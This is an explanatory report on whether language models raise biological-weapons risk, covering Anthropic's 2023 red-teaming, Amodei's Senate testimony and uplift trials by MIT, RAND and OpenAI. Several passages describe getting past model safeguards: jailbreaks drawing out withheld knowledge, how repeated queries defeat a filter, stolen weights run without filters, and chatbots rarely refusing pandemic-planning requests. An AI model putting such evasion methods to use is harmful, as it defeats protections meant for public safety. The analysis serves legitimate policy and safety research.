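1a3orn made this a second condition, the "blocker principle", and compared biological weapons with atomic bombs. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium and don't restrict physics textbooks. The blogger argued that if knowledge made up only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model could remove only 0.1% of that difficulty.

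The arithmetic works for an average attacker, but attackers differ. For someone who already has a laboratory, materials and years of practice, one missing fact may be the only remaining obstacle. The effect of a model then depends on how many such people there are and whether any of them wants to do harm. The 2023 tests could not measure how many there are. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. It also reports finding no published study that connected information from a language model with the later, physical stages of an attack.

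Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises a different objection from 1a3orn's. Like Amodei, she thinks knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons, as George Mason University (2024) explains in a summary of her work. Materials and equipment are a weaker barrier than they are for nuclear weapons, because ordinary laboratories use them for ordinary purposes. But she doubts that a written answer can convey the knowledge that matters.

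Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading civilian specialists in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced colleagues from another institute trained them. American veterans told her that their programme, which started from nothing, took about two decades to reach the same point.

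A second Soviet case is closer to the question about chatbots, because the people involved had excellent written instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, recounts that an institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce it, and made progress only after some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions then took three more years of experiments.

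The same thing happens in peaceful science. In the podcast, she describes a young researcher from Belgium who spent a year in a New York laboratory mastering a single preparation technique, then couldn't repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. She also describes how Western physicists disbelieved Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals until a Soviet scientist came to Britain after the Cold War and showed his hosts the method. He greased a thread with oil from human skin, while they had used animal grease. The British laboratory still needed about a year to match his results.

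Before any of these criticisms appeared, Amodei had told Patel that he was worried about the scattered or unwritten pieces of knowledge. He said models mostly could not supply them yet, but sometimes could.

This answers people who thought Anthropic had been alarmed by a chatbot repeating material from an encyclopaedia, but it only partly answers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She argues that analysts who expect AI to overcome the problem of tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Some tacit knowledge is like that. But a technician may also do something essential without knowing that she does it, and a team may know things together that no member knows alone. A model cannot learn such knowledge from text if nobody has written it down, and the team's knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

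She too doubts that a beginner could tell good advice from bad, and she adds that even with correct advice, he would lack the skill to carry it out or adapt it to his own laboratory. According to George Mason University's summary, she thinks new tools bring their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

The dispute is about how much of the difficulty an adviser can talk someone through. The strongest evidence for Amodei's view comes from Casagrande's former postdoctoral researcher, who had dealt with the problems in person and recognised the models' solutions as good ones. But the researcher already had the skill and was only reading the models' answers on a screen. Nobody in the 2023 project tested whether a person without the skill could have used the answers.

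Her historical evidence has limits too. The state programmes were trying to make weapons for war, which is a more demanding goal than some attackers might have, and none of the scientists had an adviser they could question at any hour. Factory staff who receive only a written protocol are in a worse position than staff who can also ask follow-up questions. The interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell the user whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture this kind of judgement, and thought the process would always need a human somewhere. Anthropic had already listed multimodal models, which can take in images as well as text, among the things to test.

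In her article she also complains that most assessments cover only the stages of making a weapon that come before production. This criticism applies less to Gryphon, whose rubric covered the whole path. But the rubric tested what a model knew about each stage separately, and her interviews suggest that a large part of making a weapon is getting the stages to work together, with different specialists and unreliable materials.

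She told Hear This Idea that she couldn't rule out that AI could help, but that she wanted analysts to ask how much a new technology would help, whether by nothing, half a percent or 10%, before assuming the worst. Anthropic said it wanted to run an experiment on a similar question.

### Whether the trend would continue

The evidence of a trend was Anthropic's remark about larger models, Gryphon's comparison with simulated earlier versions, and Amodei's statement to Patel that the trend showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. Public tests were also consistent with it. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, AI systems were mostly below expert level on multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 but soon clearly exceeded that level on most of them.

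Getting a date from a trend is harder, because a forecaster needs to know how fast the models are improving and how good they have to be before they are dangerous. Gryphon was still working out its "Red Lines" that autumn, so the danger level was a matter of opinion. Casagrande's forecast was more urgent than Anthropic's. He wrote in December 2023 that if Gryphon had done the study a year later, models that could "truly aid misuse" might already have been available. Anthropic's July 2023 estimate was between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Although both took part in the same research, their forecasts were at least half a year apart, and possibly much more.

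Casagrande also thought that a study done a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, because the models of the time didn't understand scientific concepts. He meant this as a sign of how fast the models were improving. It also means that a single round of red teaming goes out of date quickly, since a reassuring result in 2022 would have been misleading by 2023.

Elsewhere in the interview with Patel, Amodei explained why such forecasts are difficult. A model's average success at predicting text improves very smoothly as developers make the model bigger, and they can forecast it precisely. But he compared particular abilities to the weather on a given day, which is hard to predict even when the averages are well known. Knowing what to do when an experiment fails is one such ability.

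He supported his forecast with examples of abilities he had watched arrive, such as arithmetic. A fairer test would also include abilities that people expected by a certain date but that came late or not at all.

Patel raised one such failed worry, about GPT-2, a much weaker early model. Amodei and others at OpenAI had held back its details for fear of misuse, and the fear later looked silly. Amodei answered that the GPT-2 announcement had been an attempt to establish a habit of caution when nobody knew what was dangerous. He said he now had "enormously more evidence", though there was still uncertainty. He also admitted that people judge a warning partly by whether the organisation behind it has a reputation for hype.

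### Whether safeguards would keep up

In its forecast, Anthropic worried about the risks "if unmitigated", and it reported that the project had also found ways to reduce them.

Anthropic found that "straightforward changes in the training process" meaningfully reduced harmful outputs, because the model became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology. This distinction matters because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can use the same vocabulary, and a model that refused to discuss dangerous diseases would be of little use to medicine. One example Anthropic gave was Constitutional AI, its method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the improved versions.

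The other was a classifier filter, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic claimed only that filters could "make it harder" for someone to collect the many connected pieces of expert information an attack would need. Both measures were in place on its public model when it published the post.

Anthropic published no figures for either safeguard. To judge one, a reader would want to know how often the model gave harmful answers before and after it was added, how many biologists with legitimate questions the model now refused, and whether skilled people could still bypass the safeguard. Anthropic did not say whether the biosecurity experts later tried to do so.

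A filter that blocks most harmful answers may not be enough. Suppose a model would always answer correctly, and a filter blocks 90% of its harmful answers at random. Someone who needs ten pieces of information and asks once for each has almost no chance of getting them all. If he asks 50 times for each, his chance is about 95%. In practice a filter's mistakes aren't random, and about 450 blocked requests would give a company good reason to close his account. But the protection then comes largely from monitoring the account, which the filter's success rate doesn't measure.

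Training has a different weakness. Amodei told Patel that current methods leave the worrying knowledge inside the model, which is "just taught not to output" it. A new jailbreak can bring it out, and so can further training by someone with a copy of the model. Patel asked whether Anthropic could stop a government that made stealing Claude 2 its top priority. Amodei said no, "They would succeed." A thief who ran the model on his own computers could also leave out the filter.

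Even perfect protection for Claude would not have prevented misuse of other developers' models. Anthropic suspected that attackers could get dangerous capabilities from smaller models adapted from openly available ones, if companies released sufficiently capable models and nobody found new safeguards for them. The project could show that Anthropic had made its own model somewhat safer, by an amount it did not disclose. Whether the whole industry would keep pace for three years depended on competitors, open releases and regulation, and the biologists had no special knowledge of those.

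### Keeping the results secret

Withholding the results is easy to defend. A list of the areas in which models did well would be useful to an attacker, as the questions themselves would be, because it would tell him what to ask the models. Publishing the jailbreaks would also have been dangerous. In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio wrote that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think too dangerous to share, and that outsiders can't make sense of the field without taking this into account.

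The same commenter acknowledged that someone who misreads a secret example and changes their mind because of it is still wrong, and that nobody outside can correct them. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret information is making an extraordinary demand in a democracy, and that its reasoning, funding and possible biases must be above reproach. 1a3orn suggested that such organisations invite trusted people who disagree with them to work on the evidence, and pay them for their time.

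Anthropic had a plan for limited sharing. It was briefing governments and other laboratories on the details, and piloting a process for companies to report risks and safeguards to each other. It also wanted new, impartial third parties to carry out national security tests. Officials in a briefing learn more than the public does, but they hear the results from the company that produced them. Unless they have their own virologists and their own access to the model, they can do little to check those results beyond asking good questions.

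The questions, the answers and the jailbreaks had to stay secret. But Anthropic could have given the number of experts, how often they agreed with each other, the average rubric score for a smaller and a larger model, and the rate of harmful answers before and after the new training. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that two virologists agreed, say, 80% of the time. Casagrande was bound by the same concerns, and his statement still disclosed the rough size of the rubric, how many times his team asked each question and the design of the comparison with earlier versions.

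With figures of that kind, readers could have seen how large the improvement was and how well the safeguards worked, and later researchers could have compared their own results with them. The figures still wouldn't have settled whether the models were dangerous. When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2024, they still found that some studies gave little information about their methods. They also noticed that Gryphon had been involved in most of the studies they listed, so the field relied heavily on a few people's judgement of what was dangerous.

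## How the findings reached the Senate and the White House

Senators heard about the biosecurity project a day before the public could read about it. On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), quotes Blumenthal telling the witnesses he wanted to use the hearing to "write real laws, enforceable laws".

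Two professors testified alongside Amodei. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal did some of the early research behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how people can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. Of the three, only Amodei ran a company that sold AI models, and only he had test results on biology.

Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), a preview published the morning of the hearing, described Anthropic as known for releasing its technology slowly and carefully. In his written testimony, Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns with senators in March.

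### Biology as a medium-term risk

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks were bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, which had already arrived. The long-term risks came from AI systems that act by themselves and that people might be unable to control. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, came from the misuse of systems that had become much better at science and engineering. He was worried about cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry, "and especially biology". He focused on these risks in his spoken statement because of their "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

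He also wrote that the long-term risks are so abstract that making policy for them is hard, and that it might be best to begin with nearer risks that "serve as practice". On this view, a law requiring biosecurity tests would help even people who mainly feared losing control of AI, because the testers and the means of enforcement would already exist.

Amodei also explained why he expected such fast progress. He said the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times in one year, 32 to 400 times in two, and 180 to 8,000 times in three.

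These figures help explain why he told senators to make policy for the technology of 2025 or 2026. But they describe what developers put into a model, and nobody could calculate how many correct answers on Gryphon's rubric a hundredfold increase in computing would produce. The date for biology was therefore still a matter of judgement.

### The written and spoken warnings

In his written testimony, Amodei said there was "a substantial risk" that future AI systems could supply "all the missing pieces" if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he spoke to the senators. He told them that supplying the missing pieces could enable "many more actors" to carry out large-scale attacks, and called this "a grave threat to U.S. national security".

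With the condition, Amodei was describing what an unrestrained model could do, which is fairly close to what the experts had tested. When he left it out, he seemed to be describing what people could actually do with the models available in 2025 or 2026, which depends on how well safeguards work at every company. A senator who only listened could easily have thought the red teaming supported this broader claim.

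Two smaller changes between his written and spoken testimony had a similar effect. He wrote that AI could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" for an attack, but said aloud that it would enable them to carry one out, which also takes materials and intent. He also changed the "first, nascent signs of risk" to signs of danger when he spoke.

Amodei was probably just shortening a six-page document. He still told the senators that models filled in the steps "incompletely and unreliably", and he mentioned Anthropic's safeguards immediately after the warning. Blumenthal had read the full text. The written version was also strongly worded, and its introduction warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" within two to three years. But that phrase referred to AI's risks in general, while in the hearing Amodei used "grave" specifically about the biology findings.

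Amodei made the forecast stronger still when he answered questions, saying that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". People might call a one-in-five chance a substantial risk, but "likely" normally means more than half. About a week later, he told Dwarkesh Patel that it could be 50-50. An unscripted answer shouldn't count for much, but Amodei had given Congress three versions of the forecast. Blumenthal had given a fourth in his opening remarks, when he said that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" and that it might be shorter.

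### What the senators asked

Most of the questions were about other subjects (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal began with threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's investment in Anthropic, and later about Taiwanese chips and low-paid workers in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political advertisements and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Biology came up only when Blumenthal raised it or when Amodei worked it into an answer. For example, he told Hawley that new American chip factories would take perhaps five to seven years, longer than he expected some "very scary applications" to take.

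Blumenthal imagined an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", and asked whether countermeasures were possible. Anthropic's tests concerned a different risk, that a model could help a person with steps he can't manage alone. Amodei distinguished the two risks and said that truly autonomous models would probably come later. He also said that if nobody could measure the risk, all the regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

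Bengio answered the same question by calling for experts on AI, national security, and biological and chemical weapons to work together, but he thought the organisations doing this work shouldn't be for-profit. He was talking about defences against rogue AI, but his reasoning that a for-profit company may not be the best judge of a danger that could stop it from making money also applies to Anthropic's test of its own product.

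Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He recalled a private conversation in which Amodei had told him about the experts who tested Claude. He thought Amodei had also mentioned another company that used graduate students for the same task.

Amodei declined to criticise other companies. He agreed that the level of expertise "has to be very high", and said that the key in biology had been to use world experts and "to zero in on a few things". But he cared more about whether the rules could change, because a test that looks reliable may turn out not to be, however good the testers' intentions. He asked the senators to imagine inspecting aeroplanes a few years after the invention of flight, when people knew very little about why they crashed. If a law had fixed the inspectors' checklist then, they would have kept checking the wrong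 things.

In the same question, Blumenthal said that the experts had looked for risks "that Claude 2 might raise", and Amodei did not correct him. This is only weak evidence that the experts tested Claude 2, because Blumenthal was paraphrasing from memory and Amodei was answering a question about something else.

The last exchange to touch on biology was about open-source models. Amodei said the ones released so far carried relatively limited risks, but that they were "going down a very dangerous path". A company that runs its own model can change it or cut off a user who misuses it, but it can do neither once other people have copies. Russell compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and said a warning on the packet wouldn't absolve the seller if a customer built a bomb.

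### The news that week

Reporters gave biology more attention than the senators had. Bartz wrote in the Reuters article *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* that Amodei had warned of unskilled people developing biological weapons. She quoted him as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but left out his qualification, "incompletely and unreliably". She did report that he thought AI could not yet help build such a weapon.

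Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened by mentioning weapons of mass destruction. Neither Bartz nor Bloomberg mentioned the condition about guardrails. Fox News reported that AI could be "just a few years away" from giving bad actors worldwide the capacity for biological attacks. The Washington Times (2023) reported that knowledge about biological weapons might spread before any threat to humanity's existence arose.

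The senators' offices described the hearing differently. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, began its account of his questions with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, described his questions about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains, and jobs that companies had moved abroad.

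### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei wanted Congress to secure the AI supply chain (chip-making machines, chips and finished models). He wanted to preserve the American lead and keep the technology away from people who would misuse it. He said that companies like his own should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Protecting the finished model from theft matters most for the biological danger.

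He also called for compulsory testing and auditing of AI models, similar to that for cars and aeroplanes. Developers would test each new model at regular points during training, so that they could deal with any dangerous ability before continuing, and again before release. Testing would prioritise national security risks such as the misuse of biology. In his spoken statement, he said the testers should include third parties and government experts. Some companies had already promised such testing, but he suggested that a law could require it for every model and keep models off the market until they passed.

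There was no pass mark for a biology test that models would have to pass, because Gryphon had not finished its "Red Lines". Partly for this reason, Amodei also asked for government money to study how to measure what models can do. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose work is measurement and evaluation, should oversee the testing. He also supported a proposed National AI Research Resource, which could pay for such research "in the public interest rather than tied to a corporation".

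Russell and Bengio wanted a single new agency, and Blumenthal also favoured licences for companies that do high-risk work. Amodei said he didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the job, as long as it happened quickly. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, Amodei chose testing, which he said could begin with one danger and later cover many others. To focus attention on biology, he gave a target of 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

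Congress had tried to control dangerous knowledge before. According to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Congress made sharing bomb instructions illegal in narrow circumstances in the late 1990s, apparently without much effect. Amodei's plan was more likely to work because it put the duty on a small number of developers who could change their models before release. It would have been much harder to apply to models people had already downloaded.

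### Evidence that only the company could see

Sceptics had grounds to object because Amodei was asking for laws that would shape his own market, and his main evidence was a study that outsiders couldn't read. A large developer could afford months of testing by virologists more easily than a small one. Limits on open models would also help companies like Anthropic that sell access to their models without releasing them. The blogger 1a3orn later objected to laws based on secret information for similar reasons.

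Hawley pressed Amodei on who controlled the technology and did not question the biology findings. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. Amodei said this sounded broadly correct and that Google controlled no board seats. Hawley called the control of AI by a handful of companies and governments "a huge, huge problem". Compulsory testing would make that problem worse if it were expensive enough to keep new companies out.

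Blumenthal said that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and he wanted citizens to have the right to sue as a check on them. The risk of capture seems greater when the industry also has most of the expertise, as AI companies did in 2023.

But some of Amodei's requests went against Anthropic's commercial interests. He wrote that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He also asked for outside testers whose results could stop Anthropic from selling a new model.

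People who weren't selling models made similar proposals. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, testified to another Senate subcommittee that November. He wanted the government to require red teaming of models with significant risks of misuse, and to have an agency audit them. The agency would also tell Congress what new powers it needed to act when a model failed a test or an audit. A company's interest in a policy is a good reason to have someone else check the evidence, though it doesn't make the policy bad.

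Anthropic shared the evidence privately. Amodei offered any senator a more detailed briefing. He wrote that the company had recently briefed a number of US officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He did not name them, and their reaction doesn't show that they checked the results.

Anthropic was also piloting what it called a responsible disclosure process, through which AI laboratories would tell each other about risks and ways to reduce them. Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as aviation companies do, and all three witnesses thought they should. In his answer, Amodei mentioned the pilot, which he said was "less about reporting to the public, more about making the other companies aware".

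The idea makes sense as a safety measure. Competing models learn from much of the same text, so a danger in one is likely to exist in others, and an attacker whom one company blocks can try another. The idea does much less to satisfy the sceptics, because the other companies share many of Anthropic's commercial interests.

Amodei did not tell the subcommittee which laboratories had joined the pilot or what they had exchanged. *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023) reports that Anthropic and three competitors announced the Frontier Model Forum the day after the hearing. One of the Forum's purposes was collaboration on safety, so it would have suited the pilot, but belonging to it doesn't mean that the companies shared their findings on biology. In October 2023, Anthropic was still asking for a protocol for passing sensitive results between laboratories, which suggests that the pilot had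 not yet solved that problem.

### The White House commitments and the executive order

Four days before the hearing, Anthropic and six other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, had made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. According to Bloomberg, the commitments included allowing outside auditing, labeling AI-made content and investing in security. The administration sought them because AI was developing much faster than Congress could pass binding rules.

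Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He later used Anthropic's biology project as an example. A company that hires leading experts for months and one that hires graduate students can both say they have done red teaming, and both would meet a vague commitment to do it. He also pointed out that companies under economic pressure "can cut corners".

Anthropic had nearly finished its six months of testing when it made the commitments, so the promise to test for biological risks required little extra work. It is less clear whether its findings influenced the wording. Amodei said only that the concept of red teaming had played "a prominent role" in the commitments, and several other companies were also doing red teaming.

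President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, at the end of October. Anthropic had briefed officials by July, so some people in government knew about the red teaming findings before the order, but the briefings are not evidence that those people helped write it or that the findings changed its text. Casagrande described Gryphon's work at length five weeks after the signing and did not mention the order. Inglesby asked the Senate to commission a rapid assessment of whether the order would deal adequately with the worst biological risks or whether Congress needed to act soon.

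### The box of test tubes

Bloomberg Law reported in August 2024 that Casagrande had gone to the White House to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He carried a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, onto the grounds. It held a dozen test tubes whose contents could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly. A chatbot had provided the recipe.

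Hiebert (2025) retold the story in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, written for the Canadian magazine The Walrus. He identified the chatbot as Claude and dated the visit to early 2023. He thought it confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction.

The third account, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), credits Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, and it gave him accurate instructions and identified which raw materials to buy. He packed test tubes of the unassembled pieces in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks.

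| Account | Who got the recipe | From which chatbot | Who took the box to the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | Casagrande | "An AI chatbot" | Casagrande |
| Hiebert | Not stated | Claude | Casagrande |
| The New York Times | Esvelt | ChatGPT | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt's |

Most of this is consistent if Casagrande was the colleague. Esvelt would have prepared the box, Casagrande would have carried it, and Bloomberg Law would have been simplifying when it said the chatbot gave Casagrande the recipe.

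The two accounts contradict each other about which chatbot was used. The New York Times is the better source on this point, because its reporters interviewed Esvelt about his chatbot experiments, while Hiebert gives no source for naming Claude. Gryphon's work on Claude was public by 2025, so a writer who knew about it could easily have assumed that Casagrande's box came from the same project. Hiebert's date is also doubtful. The New York Times wrote in April 2026 that the demonstration had taken place "nearly three years ago", which points to the spring or summer of 2023, or a little later.

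According to the best available account, a scientist outside Gryphon made the box with a model from one of Anthropic's competitors, so it probably did not result from Anthropic's exercise. It was also unrelated to Gryphon's rubric. Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, but The New York Times does not connect that work with the box. Casagrande did not mention the box in his December 2023 statement.

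As evidence about chatbots, the box has some of the same limits as the red teaming. Esvelt knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, and there was no comparison with someone who used only a search engine. He also left the pieces unassembled, so the demonstration stopped before the stage where Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says tacit knowledge matters most. It can't support Hiebert's claim about anyone with an internet connection. But it did show officials that a person could obtain the ingredients as well as the instructions, which a rubric can't show. That part of the danger depends on the companies that sell biological materials, and safer chatbots would only partly reduce it.

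## Trials that compared people with and without a model

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers ran several versions of the experiment that Anthropic had left for later, comparing people who used a model with a similar group who did not. The results range from no measurable benefit to scores far above those of people who had only the internet. They depend on which models people used, how long they had, and whether they were writing a plan or doing laboratory work.

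### What a comparison adds, and what it costs

A red team of virologists can establish that a model gives good answers. A controlled comparison tests whether people can use the model, because participants have to think of the questions themselves, decide whether to trust the answers, and apply them. The organisers assign people to the groups at random. Otherwise, the most confident computer users might all choose the group with the model, and their skill would be mistaken for uplift from the model.

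The main resource these trials need is people's time. In RAND's trial of attack planning, 45 researchers had up to 80 hours each, or 3,600 hours in all. Participants in the largest laboratory trial spent about 22,600 hours at the bench, roughly 150 times as long as Anthropic's whole 2023 project. Specialists then have to grade the results. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that OpenAI paid its expert participants $100 an hour. He also points out that readers may doubt the results if AI companies fund the trials, but that a non-profit or a university may not be able to get unreleased or unrestricted models.

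Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they ask for a written plan or set laboratory tasks that need similar skills but produce something harmless. Even written work carries some risk. In OpenAI's trial, each of the five tasks concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single recipe. Participants had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, because every repeat of the trial teaches more people about the subject.

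That last precaution reduces statistical power, which is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 20% succeed with a model. If a researcher tests ten people in each group, the internet-only group will do at least as well as the other about 38% of the time by luck. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard. All the trials described here had fewer than half that many in each group.

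### A classroom exercise with no comparison group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first widely cited test with non-experts, an hour-long exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kevin Esvelt, a co-author, also prepared the box of test tubes that reached the White House. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots to help them plan how to cause a pandemic. The exercise was not a controlled comparison.

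The chatbots named viruses that specialists already regard as threats, pointed the students to published methods, and seldom refused requests. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such agents "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

A one-hour exercise with chatbots cannot support that conclusion. The students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group worked without a chatbot, so nobody knows how much they would have found without one. Nobody kept detailed records or repeated the prompts, and the paper relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they had a better idea of what to ask than most beginners.

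In their methods section, Soice and colleagues called the work a qualitative classroom exercise and not a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. In one case the chatbots left out an essential requirement, and a student with no training in biology would have had no obvious way of noticing. The exercise did show that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, since two of the three groups got past the occasional refusals and the third met none.

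### RAND's attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial with Gryphon. Twelve main teams of three researchers played attackers, and each had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a model labelled LLM A in the report, and the third had the internet and LLM B.

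Eight specialists, two of them from Gryphon, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operational side, meaning how the attackers would organise and carry out the attack. RAND calculated viability by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root, which penalises a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. For example, one team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

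| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both models together | p-value, both models against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. Teams with a model scored slightly lower overall, by 0.22 points. No team produced a plan that the specialists considered satisfactory.

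Seven weeks before RAND published its final report on the study, Casagrande told Schumer's forum that teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better", while the scientific side was not significantly different. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. The final report also found no significant difference on the scientific side, but it did not find significantly better operational planning. The largest gain was 0.88 points, for operations with LLM A, with a p-value of 0.14. With LLM B, operational scores were slightly lower than with the internet alone.

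RAND's report does not discuss Casagrande's version, so the reason for the difference can only be inferred. He may have been thinking only of LLM A, since he wrote of teams with "a frontier LLM". He may also have seen early scores, because the specialists first scored the plans individually and then revised their scores after a two-day meeting, lowering them by more than half a point on average. Or someone may have analysed the scores differently. Four specialists scored the operational side of each plan, so four plans yield 16 scores. An analyst who treated these as 16 separate pieces of evidence would get a much smaller p-value than one who counted four plans. Most likely, Casagrande was reporting an early analysis in which LLM A's advantage looked firmer than it turned out to be. The final figures are better evidence because readers can see them.

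Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and found no conclusive evidence that even the LLM A group's advantage came from the model. The team that scored 4.50 for operations had concentrated on the operational side of its plan after getting the biology badly wrong.

The trial is also weak evidence of what the models could have done without safeguards. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to searching the internet. One team said it "just saves time". LLM B gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking it. The experts in Anthropic's 2023 project had been taught how to get past refusals and had used a version without the public monitoring. These differences could explain why they were more alarmed than RAND's teams, even if the models were about equally capable.

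RAND added three teams to see how much the participants' background mattered. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, got the best score, 5.24, but it did so by reading the scientific literature carefully, not by relying on the model. Its score is less certain than the others because only four specialists graded it and they did not hold the usual discussion. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. In a trial with four teams per condition, one unusually diligent team could hide a real effect or create a false one.

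RAND estimated that its trial could have detected a change in viability of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. Its main conclusion, that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, is therefore stronger than the figures alone support. Walsh also objects to RAND's claim that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the trial tested only the writing of plans. The report is more careful near the end, where it says that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

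### OpenAI's 100 participants

OpenAI published a larger study within days of RAND's, also with Gryphon's help. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours.

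Gryphon wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and a detailed rubric for grading participants' answers. The rubric it had made for Anthropic in 2023 instead listed questions for the model. The graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4. Casagrande co-wrote the report.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. GPT-4 did not save the participants time or make the tasks feel easier.

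OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant, a finding that depends on a correction for multiple comparisons. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold would be 0.0025. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which could make as many as 50 comparisons and a threshold of 0.001.

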